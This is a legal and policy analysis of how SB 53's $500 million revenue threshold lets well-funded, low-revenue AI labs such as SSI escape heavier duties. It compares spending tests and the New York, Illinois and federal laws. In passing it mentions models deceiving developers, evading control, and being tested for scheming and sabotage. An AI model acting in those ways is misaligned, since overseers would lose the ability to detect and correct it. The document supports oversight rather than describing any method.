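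Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips, according to The Indian Express. If each chip and its cooling took 2.5 kilowatts, a gigawatt would power 400,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than the newer chip in the table, together they would pass 10^26 operations in about three days.

### The candidates

SSI is the clearest candidate. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion for its total funding, including $5 billion from Nvidia. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Even if a court counted bank interest as revenue, $8 billion at 4 percent would earn $320 million a year, which is below the $500 million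 threshold.

If Nvidia controlled SSI, Nvidia's revenue would count toward the test and put SSI far above $500 million, but control seems unlikely. The companies did not disclose the price of the investment. At SSI's last reported valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would have bought about 14 percent of the company, and at a higher valuation it would have bought less.

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Reports of its next round differ widely. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (September 2026) put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion. By November 9, the $5 billion round was nearly complete, according to iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на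 Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian summary of Business Insider's reporting. If Nvidia supplied half of the $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, it would gain only about 6 percent of the company.

Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in 2025. It has since held talks to raise another $2.5 billion and signed billion-dollar computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). Renting computing power from SpaceX does not by itself make Reflection its affiliate.

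Many smaller laboratories have a similar profile. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", new research laboratories that often put long-term research ahead of sales. Together they raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had nothing on sale. If the count includes SSI's $8 billion, the other 28 raised an average of about $540 million. That would pay for a few bare training runs but, on the assumptions above, hardly more than one complete development program. Most probably raised less, because a few large rounds account for much of the money.

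DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, can also draw on large amounts of capital. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) and that Moonshot had closed a round valuing it at $50 billion. Both plan to list their shares in 2027. Listing would normally require them to publish their accounts, which would show whether each exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold.

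| Laboratory | Money raised or sought | Revenue | Controlling parent | Model above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7 billion to $8 billion raised | No product on sale reported | None known | Possible; training figures not public |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion raised; $5 billion more close to completion | Sells fine-tuning and hosting; total unclear | None known | None known; Inkling about 1.1 × 10^25 |
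| Reflection | $2 billion raised; talks about $2.5 billion more | Unclear | None known | None known; unlikely for Beam |
| Mistral (France) | €1.7 billion in its September 2025 round | Sells to businesses; total unclear | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | At least $12 billion close to completion | Unclear | Its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer | None known; V3 about 3.3 × 10^24 |
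| Moonshot | Total unclear; valued at $50 billion | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Other neolabs | About $15 billion among 28, if the total includes SSI | At least 19 of all 29 had nothing on sale | Varies | None known |

The revenue column is the weakest part of this evidence. SSI's revenue is almost certainly below $500 million. Thinking Machines' and Reflection's probably is too, because both companies are young and have only recently released models. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot have been selling for longer. Without accounts for the previous calendar year, outsiders cannot be sure which tier these companies would fall in.

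### How large their models are

Published details make it possible to estimate how much computing some of these models took. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 41 billion active parameters, which it trained on 45 trillion tokens, as it explained in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

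That is about a ninth of the compute trigger. The company then trained Inkling further with reinforcement learning, which also counts. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, it collected more than 30 million rollouts, or recorded attempts at a task. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so each token in a rollout requires about 3.3 × 10^11 operations. To supply the remaining 8.9 × 10^25 operations, 30 million rollouts would have had to average about 9 million tokens each. Inkling can handle at most 1 million tokens at a time, so its total is almost certainly below 10^26 operations.

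Reflection's first model, Beam, has 23 billion active parameters, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Reflection had not yet released the technical details when it unveiled Beam in October 2026, but by the same rule, initial training would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 16 times as many as Inkling's used. A very large reinforcement learning run could make up some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

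Thinking Machines' newer Inkling 2 Small has only 17 billion active parameters and would have needed about 980 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Smaller laboratories are further below it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. That took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or a seventy-fifth of the threshold.

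These laboratories are below the compute trigger partly because they build models that use a small fraction of their parameters at a time and so need less compute to train and run. A laboratory's revenue does not affect its duties until it trains a much larger model.

Nobody can make this kind of estimate for SSI, because it has published no figures for any model. It may not need 10^26 operations. Sutskever has told associates that he is not using OpenAI's methods and has found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. But a company that only needed small training runs would have less reason to increase its computing power tenfold.

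Globes also reports speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep updating its weights as it processes text. If so, it would be hard to say when training ended. SB 53 counts modifications that the developer "applies", and it is unclear whether that includes automatic updates during use. Such a model might start below the threshold of 10^26 operations and pass it months later, without a new training run to alert anyone.

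The absence of a known case is also weak evidence that none exists, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state when it starts training a frontier model. A laboratory in the table could therefore already be a smaller frontier developer without the public or the state knowing.

### A laboratory that never releases its model

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its 60 employees use the model to write software, run experiments and design its successor. The laboratory has no customers and no revenue, and it isn't part of a larger group.

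A laboratory with revenue below the $500 million threshold does not have to write a safety framework or summarize the risks from internal use of its model. If nobody outside the company can use the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. Such a laboratory could run the model continuously on its own research without assessing whether the model can evade control.

The laboratory could let outsiders help develop or test the model, because that does not count as deployment under the definition in AGORA's copy of the Act. In August 2026, Globes reported rumors that people close to Sutskever were already testing an SSI model. Any such tests would not have required a report, even if the model was above the compute trigger.

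The laboratory might also earn money from the model without deploying it. Suppose it uses the model to design drugs and sells the designs for $400 million a year. The buyers never use the model, so these sales probably would not count as deployment. The laboratory's revenue would still be under $500 million, and it would still owe no report.

Incident reporting, the ban on false statements and whistleblower protection still apply, but each could have little effect in a laboratory like this.

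The duty to report incidents clearly covers internal use of a model, because the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved such use. But the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Act does not require this laboratory to look for incidents. Deception by the model is the only kind of incident the laboratory must report before any harm occurs, and a laboratory with poor monitoring is less likely to notice deception.

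A laboratory can comply with SB 53's ban on false statements by publishing nothing about its model's dangers. The law also excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Whistleblower protection is potentially the strongest of the three. Chilson warned that it could work as a "layoff shield", since an employee facing dismissal could seek an injunction on fairly weak evidence and the company could not have it suspended during an appeal. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer needs such employees to write and follow its framework, while a 60-person laboratory with no duty to assess risk may have none. If Chilson is right about the burden, the laboratory also has a small incentive not to give anyone that job.

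Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they would first have to know about them.

If the same laboratory belonged to a group with $600 million in revenue, it would have to produce both a framework and the internal-use summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the September 2025 amendments removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The revenue test therefore determines whether state officials receive the internal-use summaries.

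### Why low revenue and secrecy go together

An AI laboratory usually earns money by letting customers use its models, which counts as deployment. A laboratory that keeps its models to itself therefore tends to have little revenue, and not deploying lets it avoid both the transparency report and the heavier duties. Only large frontier developers, most of which also release models, must submit internal-use summaries, so the requirement misses an independent laboratory that does all its work in private.

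Among independent laboratories that sell only AI, a lack of revenue often means that few outsiders have seen the model. But a startup could release a model widely for free and earn almost nothing. A company like Google would owe the summaries even if it trained a model only for its own staff, because its advertising revenue counts.

SSI comes closest to this pattern. It has said it will not release a product until it develops superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts in nearly all fields, according to JNS, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. At the time, SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and required job candidates to put their phones in a signal-blocking case before entering its offices. This secrecy may protect research that SSI considers dangerous or valuable, so it is not evidence of carelessness, but it leaves outsiders with very little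 information about the company.

SSI's plans may have changed. Gavin Baker, who runs a fund that invested in SSI, said in August 2026 that the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes. No launch has been publicly confirmed. If SSI releases a frontier model to customers, it will have to publish at least the basic transparency report.

### A laboratory that releases open weights

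Suppose a laboratory with little revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights online under a free license. This is clearly deployment, so the laboratory must publish the basic transparency report no later than the release.

Inkling is far below the compute trigger, but Thinking Machines already publishes most of the information that SB 53 would require in a transparency report. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the developer's legal name, the release date, the license, the intended uses, the languages and the types of input and output. SB 53 accepts a model card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so a version of Inkling above the trigger would need little or no extra paperwork.

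The company also went much further than the Act would require of a smaller frontier developer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it described how it had tested Inkling and its smaller version:

- Its own staff tested whether the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and could put that knowledge to use. They also tested responses to direct requests for harmful content and to harmful prompts with text, images and sound in 17 languages.
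- Four outside organizations had access before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.
- The company fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone could make them.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It published this conclusion with no legal duty to do so, although a large frontier developer must summarize much the same kind of information in its transparency report.

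Thinking Machines used a different standard from SB 53's, asking whether Inkling would add to the risk already posed by other open-weight models. Developers can choose their own comparison in a voluntary assessment. Under SB 53, the exclusion for publicly available information does not apply if the only other source is a foundation model, so a large frontier developer could not dismiss a dangerous ability just because a rival's downloadable model also had it.

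When a laboratory keeps its model internal, the main concerns are theft, misuse by staff and loss of control, and few people can detect a problem. When a laboratory releases open weights, both independent researchers and criminals can examine the model. Thinking Machines acknowledged that "release is irreversible", so an assessment completed after release can only warn people.

In November 2026, Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker, its service for customizing models, while keeping the weights closed. It planned to release the weights a week later, once outside safety tests were complete, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. If Inkling 2 Small had been a frontier model, the Tinker launch would already have counted as deployment. A large frontier developer would have had to publish summaries of its risk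 assessments at that point, before the outside tests had finished, although it could have added their results later.

### Is the exemption temporary?

Supporters of the exemption can argue that it affects very few laboratories, that those laboratories may publish safety information anyway, and that any successful one will soon earn more than $500 million. The evidence supports the first point for now. No laboratory in the table has a model known to exceed 10^26 operations, and only a handful have billions of dollars to spend. But with so few laboratories, the heavier duties would also cost the state little to administer. And the number of exempt developers is a poor measure of the danger if one model could cause a catastrophe.

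Voluntary publication is harder to rely on. Thinking Machines has good commercial reasons to publish, because it wants developers to trust Inkling and pay to customize it on Tinker. SSI has no such customers, and when JNS described its website, it contained little beyond a 223-word mission statement. The law therefore requires the least disclosure about the laboratories with the least reason to publish voluntarily. A laboratory could also stop publishing if a test went badly or if it had to cut costs, and SB 53 would not prevent this.

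The third argument works well for a laboratory that sells access to its models. Investors in companies like SSI eventually want a return, and Globes reported that some were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. A sale of SSI could also end the exemption. Globes has linked SSI to an acquisition offer from Meta, which SSI reportedly declined. If SSI had accepted, Meta's revenue would have counted toward SSI's total.

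Even a laboratory that passes the revenue test may not take on the heavier duties until long after it has built a dangerous model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a powerful model in June 2027, keeps it in-house, and starts selling access in January 2028. It earns $3 billion that year but becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029, a year and a half after it finished the model. By then it may have used the model to build one or two successors.

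A laboratory that gives away its model's weights may never reach the $500 million threshold, even if many people use the model. Inkling's license, for example, lets other companies host the model and charge for it. If a future frontier model had the same terms, the hosting companies could earn $2 billion a year from it while its developer earned $50 million from customization and remained in the lower tier.

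The timing problem is most extreme under SSI's original plan, which was to develop superintelligence first and sell products afterwards. By SSI's own account, its most powerful model would therefore exist before it had any significant revenue. Without that revenue, SSI would have only the lighter duties unless a larger company took control of it, even if it had passed the compute trigger years earlier.

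## Would a test of spending or capital close the gap?

Training a frontier model takes a lot of money, but a laboratory can do it without selling anything. A threshold based on spending could therefore put the heavier duties on a well-funded laboratory before it had any customers. Legislators had an example of such a threshold in July 2025, because the Anthropic proposal that supplied their first revenue figure also contained a spending figure.

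### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) recommended rules for only the largest developers. Its example thresholds, joined by "or", were annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" and research and development (R&D) or capital expenditures (purchases of long-lived assets such as data centers) "on the order of $1 billion annually". Anthropic had discussed these examples internally and invited startups to comment on where the thresholds should be.

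Anthropic did not specify whether meeting either figure would be enough, or whether legislators should pick one. If either were enough, a laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending would have been subject to the full duties. Of the two, SB 53 adopted only a revenue test.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the federal government, was clearer. It proposed covering a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue" or spends over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. The revenue figure now matches California's, but revenue from other businesses, such as groceries or rockets, would not count. The proposal no longer includes capital expenditure. Anthropic easily passes the revenue test, so the spending test would add nothing to its own duties but would cover rivals that have yet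 to sell much.

### Five possible measures

| Measure | Developers it would add | Who could check it | When a firm would know its status | How a firm could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI R&D spending | Laboratories that spend heavily before they sell | Auditors, if the law defined the category | Roughly when it sets its budget | Classify research as product work; have a partner pay for it |
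| Yearly capital expenditure | Owners of chips and data centers | Anyone, for listed companies; auditors, for private ones | When it orders the equipment | Rent instead of buying |
| Computing bought in a year | Laboratories that run many experiments or train many smaller models | Cloud companies, from their bills | When it signs the contract | Take computing from an investor in return for shares |
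| Money raised | Startups with rich investors | Investors; securities regulators, for some rounds | The day the round closes | Borrow, or rely on a wealthy owner |
| Valuation | Companies that investors expect to succeed | Investors in the latest round; the stock market, for listed companies | When someone buys shares at a known price | Delay the next round, or raise money without setting a price |

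Capital expenditure is the least suitable of these measures for AI laboratories, because many rent their computing power. R&D World reports that Anthropic has committed more than $130 billion to computing from Amazon and Microsoft. Rent is normally an operating cost, so a laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on rented chips and have almost no capital expenditure. A retailer that had trained one frontier model would meet the same threshold by building $1 billion worth of stores.

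Computing purchases are a closer measure of what a laboratory does, and the state could check the laboratory's records against a cloud company's bills. At the $4 to $6 an hour assumed earlier for a newer chip, $1 billion buys between 6 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 operations. Some of that computing would go to answering customers' questions, so the law would have to specify whether to count it. The law would also need a way to price computing that an investor supplied in exchange for shares, which brings back SB 1047's problem of estimating a market rate.

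A test of money raised would cover a large developer earliest. A laboratory that raises $3 billion would pass the threshold before spending any of it. But a laboratory funded by its founder's fortune or a hedge fund's profits may raise nothing from outside investors. Legislators would also have to choose a period. If they counted only the past year's investments, a laboratory could drop below the threshold while still spending money it had raised 18 months earlier. A laboratory that passed the threshold would stay above it permanently if they counted everything raised since its founding.

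Valuation depends on what investors expect, so it can change when the company hasn't. In 2025, Anthropic announced a valuation of $183 billion, about 36 times its revenue run rate of just over $5 billion. If investors had valued it at half that multiple, the valuation would have halved with no change in the company's models.

R&D spending is the best of the five, mainly because a company chooses how much to spend and can predict when the duties will apply. Its weakness is the threshold of $1 billion a year. A complete program to develop one frontier model might cost $560 million to $830 million, by the rough estimate earlier. A laboratory with $2 billion could spend $650 million a year for three years and train a frontier model while staying below the threshold. If the law instead added up spending over three years, the laboratory would reach $1 billion after about 18 months.

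### Four invented firms

Suppose four firms have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their finances stay the same from year to year. The table shows which firms would have the heavier duties under SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million and under a spending threshold of $1 billion a year.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI R&D spending | Revenue alone | Spending alone | Either | Both |
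|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $8 billion | $6 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory without sales | None | $2 billion | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supermarket group | $40 billion | $200 million | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Startup | $30 million | $350 million | No | No | No | No |

Replacing revenue with spending would cover the laboratory without sales but exempt the supermarket group, which has an equally large model and could easily afford to comply. A test that could be met by either revenue or spending would cover both companies, while one that required both criteria would cover only the established laboratory. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, pointed out the same effect in SB 1047. An alternative performance test had widened the bill's coverage, and the later $100 million cost condition narrowed it.

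None of the four versions covers the startup.

### Spending tests in federal proposals

Congress's 2026 debate on frontier AI began with a draft bill that used a revenue test much like California's. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the discussion draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June. It put the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the lighter duties also had a revenue minimum, of $50 million. The laboratory without sales and the startup would therefore have had no duties as frontier developers. The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, so the two firms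 might have lost their duties under SB 53 as well.

Obernolte's next text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated July 22. It removed the revenue minimum for the lighter duties and added a spending test for the heavier ones. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures over the preceding 36 months. Developers would recalculate both totals on the first day of each month. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety practices.

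A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests in that definition, which produces an odd result. Over three years the startup has $90 million in revenue and $1.05 billion in spending, so it would have the heavier duties. The laboratory without sales has spent $6 billion and would not. A laboratory needs only about $17 million a year in sales to meet the revenue test, so the only big spenders exempt from the heavier duties would be those with almost no sales.

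The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to develop, only Congress could lower the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended more flexibility, so that policymakers could change a threshold's value or replace the measure itself if it no longer worked.

Two other proposals do not use a revenue test. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), a draft federal statute, would require a safety framework from any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI R&D over 36 months, with no compute trigger. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26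 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI's spending test counts all of a developer's training, unlike SB 1047, which applied its cost test to each model separately.

| Proposal | Financial condition | Established laboratory | Laboratory without sales | Supermarket group | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | $1 billion in AI R&D over 36 months | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
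| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI R&D | Yes | Yes | No, if it earns nothing from AI | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development, both over 36 months | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ARI, 2026 | $100 million on training in the past year | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

ARI's threshold would exclude few developers that meet the compute trigger, because a single run of 10^26 operations probably costs more than $100 million at current rental prices. Its weakness is that it counts only one year of spending. A laboratory could finish a model, use it in-house for the next year with little further training, and fall below the threshold.

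### What would count as AI spending?

Company accounts often include a line for R&D, but there is no standard line for AI research. Legislators would have to define one, and companies would have to decide how much of a shared data center or a software engineer's salary belongs in it. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million running a computing cluster and uses it for research 45 percent of the time. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, which suggests $405 million. Ball counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, which on one reading means none of the $900 million. If research took 55 percent of the cluster's time, Ball's wording might count the full $900 million.

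Chip purchases cause a similar problem because accounting rules usually spread their cost over several years. If a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its accounts show a cost of $300 million a year, or $900 million after three years. Ball measures spending by standard accounting rules, so the purchase might never push the laboratory past $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by counting amounts "paid or incurred", however the company records them.

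The advantage of Ball's reliance on accounts is that an auditor has checked the figures, but audits take time. Suppose a laboratory's three-year spending passes $1 billion in February 2029. If its audited accounts for that year are ready at the end of March 2030, the laboratory would have another 120 days under Ball's draft, until late July 2030. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would qualify on March 1, 2029 and need a framework by May 30, provided Congress had passed the Act at least a year earlier, but it would have to rely on its own unaudited figures.

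A private company's spending would be even harder for outsiders to check than its revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 became public because Bloomberg saw company documents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Companies seeking investment often publicize their sales but have less reason to publicize their research spending. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring large frontier developers to register and making the list public, so journalists could ask why a well-funded laboratory was missing from it.

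A company close to the line could also move a payment from December to January, or have an affiliate pay for research. A 36-month total makes shifting the payment much less useful, since it stays in the count for three years. Counting affiliates' spending should deal with the other tactic. However, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests letting the regulator designate individual companies that have plainly structured themselves to evade the rules.

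The political objection to an either-or test is that it would cover young companies, which Wiener wanted to spare. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research isn't small, even if it is young. For the laboratory without sales, the $2 million compliance cost assumed earlier would be 0.1 percent of spending. Thomas makes a similar point about his proposal for an industry body that writes and enforces safety rules. He wants startups that train frontier models to be members, partly so that they have a say in the rules, and argues that the cost of taking part would "pale beside frontier-scale compute". The objection is stronger against a 36-month test, which can cover a company like the startup, but even then $2 million is less than 0.6 percent of a year's research spending.

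### Extending one duty to everyone

A new threshold would impose either all of the heavier duties on a developer or none. Legislators could instead keep the revenue test and extend one duty to every frontier developer. Reporting on internal use is the obvious candidate, because a smaller developer files no regular reports if it keeps its model private.

Deleting the word "large" from that duty would achieve very little by itself. The duty requires a developer to send the state "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it. The law does not require smaller developers to make such assessments, so they might have nothing to send. Legislators would also have to require the assessments and extend the civil penalty to smaller developers.

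Four reports a year could be a burden for a laboratory with 30 employees. Anthropic's 2026 framework suggests risk reports every six months. Two short, confidential reports a year might be a fair compromise for a smaller developer.

ARI's blueprint defines "deployment" to include a developer's own use of its model, which suggests a simpler change. If SB 53 did the same, a smaller developer would have to publish a basic transparency report when it began using a frontier model internally. The report would contain nothing about the model's dangers, but the state would learn that the model existed. A confidential notice to the Office of Emergency Services would achieve this without revealing the model to the developer's competitors.

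The FRONTIER Act would extend several other duties to all frontier developers. They would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and they would all be subject to civil penalties. Their transparency reports would have to cover risk assessments made under their safety frameworks, although only large developers must have a framework. The bill would still require internal-use summaries only from large frontier developers.

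Extending the internal-use duties would probably do more about laboratories that work in private than an either-or test would. It would cover both the startup and the laboratory without sales, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI spending. It would do less about a startup that releases a dangerous model's weights. For that case, requiring risk assessments in every transparency report would be more useful. Extending the duties would also leave smaller developers without a published framework that the state could hold them to.

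Both changes would still depend on the compute threshold. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by its capabilities, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That definition would cover a dangerous model regardless of how much computing or money went into it, but someone would have to test the model first, and only the laboratory can arrange those tests before release.

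## Which other laws use the revenue test, and who can change California's?

New York and Illinois have copied California's $500 million revenue test into their own frontier AI laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The test has greater consequences in both states than in California. Illinois, for example, uses it to decide which developers must pay for a yearly independent audit.

### New York gave up a spending test

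New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025 originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. The governor signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the new revenue threshold identical to SB 53's.

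New York's original test would have covered the well-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses, because a single training run of 10^26 operations probably costs more than $100 million. The state created this gap when it changed the test before the law took effect.

The amendment also dropped a rule about distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller model with similar abilities. The original law covered distilled models with computing costs above $5 million, according to JD Supra. The new definition counts only training operations, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the law, however closely it matches the larger one.

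A large frontier developer has some duties in New York that it does not have in California. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The office will publish the names of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves large, which they cannot do in California.

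These developers also pay for the office. The law divides the cost "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the basis for the shares. If the office cost $3 million a year and six developers filed, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, the largest groups would pay almost all of the cost, and a developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay very little.

Under the amended RAISE Act, smaller frontier developers must publish the same basic transparency report as in California and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. But only large developers face civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no whistleblower section and gives private parties no right to sue. If a smaller developer hid an incident, the Act itself would not allow the state to fine it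 or an employee to sue it.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It would therefore apply from April 1, 2030, to a developer that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2029.

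The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits from 2030 for developers with more than $100 million in revenue, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier and exempts developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which California's bill would have covered.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor sees the developer's unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, where it has departed from them and how good its internal controls are. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving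 it. The audit checks compliance with the bill's disclosure and framework duties, so a clean report does not certify that a model is safe.

An exemption from this audit benefits a developer more than an exemption from disclosure. A company writes its own framework and transparency reports and can word them cautiously, but it doesn't control what an auditor finds in its records. The audit is also likely to cost more than writing the documents.

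No auditor reviews a company's decision that its revenue is too low to require an audit. The laboratory in the earlier example had $520 million in revenue before cloud companies' fees and $481 million after them. It could use the lower figure and never hire an auditor who might question it. The Illinois Attorney General could challenge the figure in court but would first need a reason to suspect it.

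A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer might want its model to meet that definition, because the bill would shield developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol.

### Small differences in the wording

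All three laws count affiliates' revenue, use the preceding calendar year and set the compute trigger at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of them defines "control" or "annual gross revenues", so New York and Illinois have the same uncertainty as California about cloud sales, minority investors and exchange rates. None adjusts the $500 million for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money, which would slowly bring more developers into the top tier.

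The New York and Illinois definitions make it clear that two companies controlled by one individual are affiliates, while in California this has to be inferred. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a "person" to include an individual, and the engrossed Illinois bill does the same. Both definitions also include a "group of persons acting in concert", so if two giant companies jointly ran a laboratory, a court could treat them as one controlling person and count the revenue of both.

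California and New York define a frontier developer by reference to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The engrossed Illinois bill omits those words and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. California's phrase is the best evidence that a company fine-tuning a model need not count the computing power that someone else used on it. A hospital group that lightly fine-tuned another firm's frontier model would therefore have a weaker argument in Illinois that it is not a frontier developer, and if it had $2 billion in revenue, it could need an audit as well as a framework.

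| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that begin above $500 million | Framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | The same, plus a filing with the state and a share of its costs | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports, for every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty, for large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
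| Agency that may recommend changes | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the Attorney General |
| First report due | January 1, 2027 | 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

### Congress could override all three

The main federal bill that would affect the test is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which uses the lower revenue figure and the spending condition from the previous section. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a state had later added a spending test to bring more developers under those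 duties, a court might well have struck down the change.

On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would replace this ban with a minimum federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

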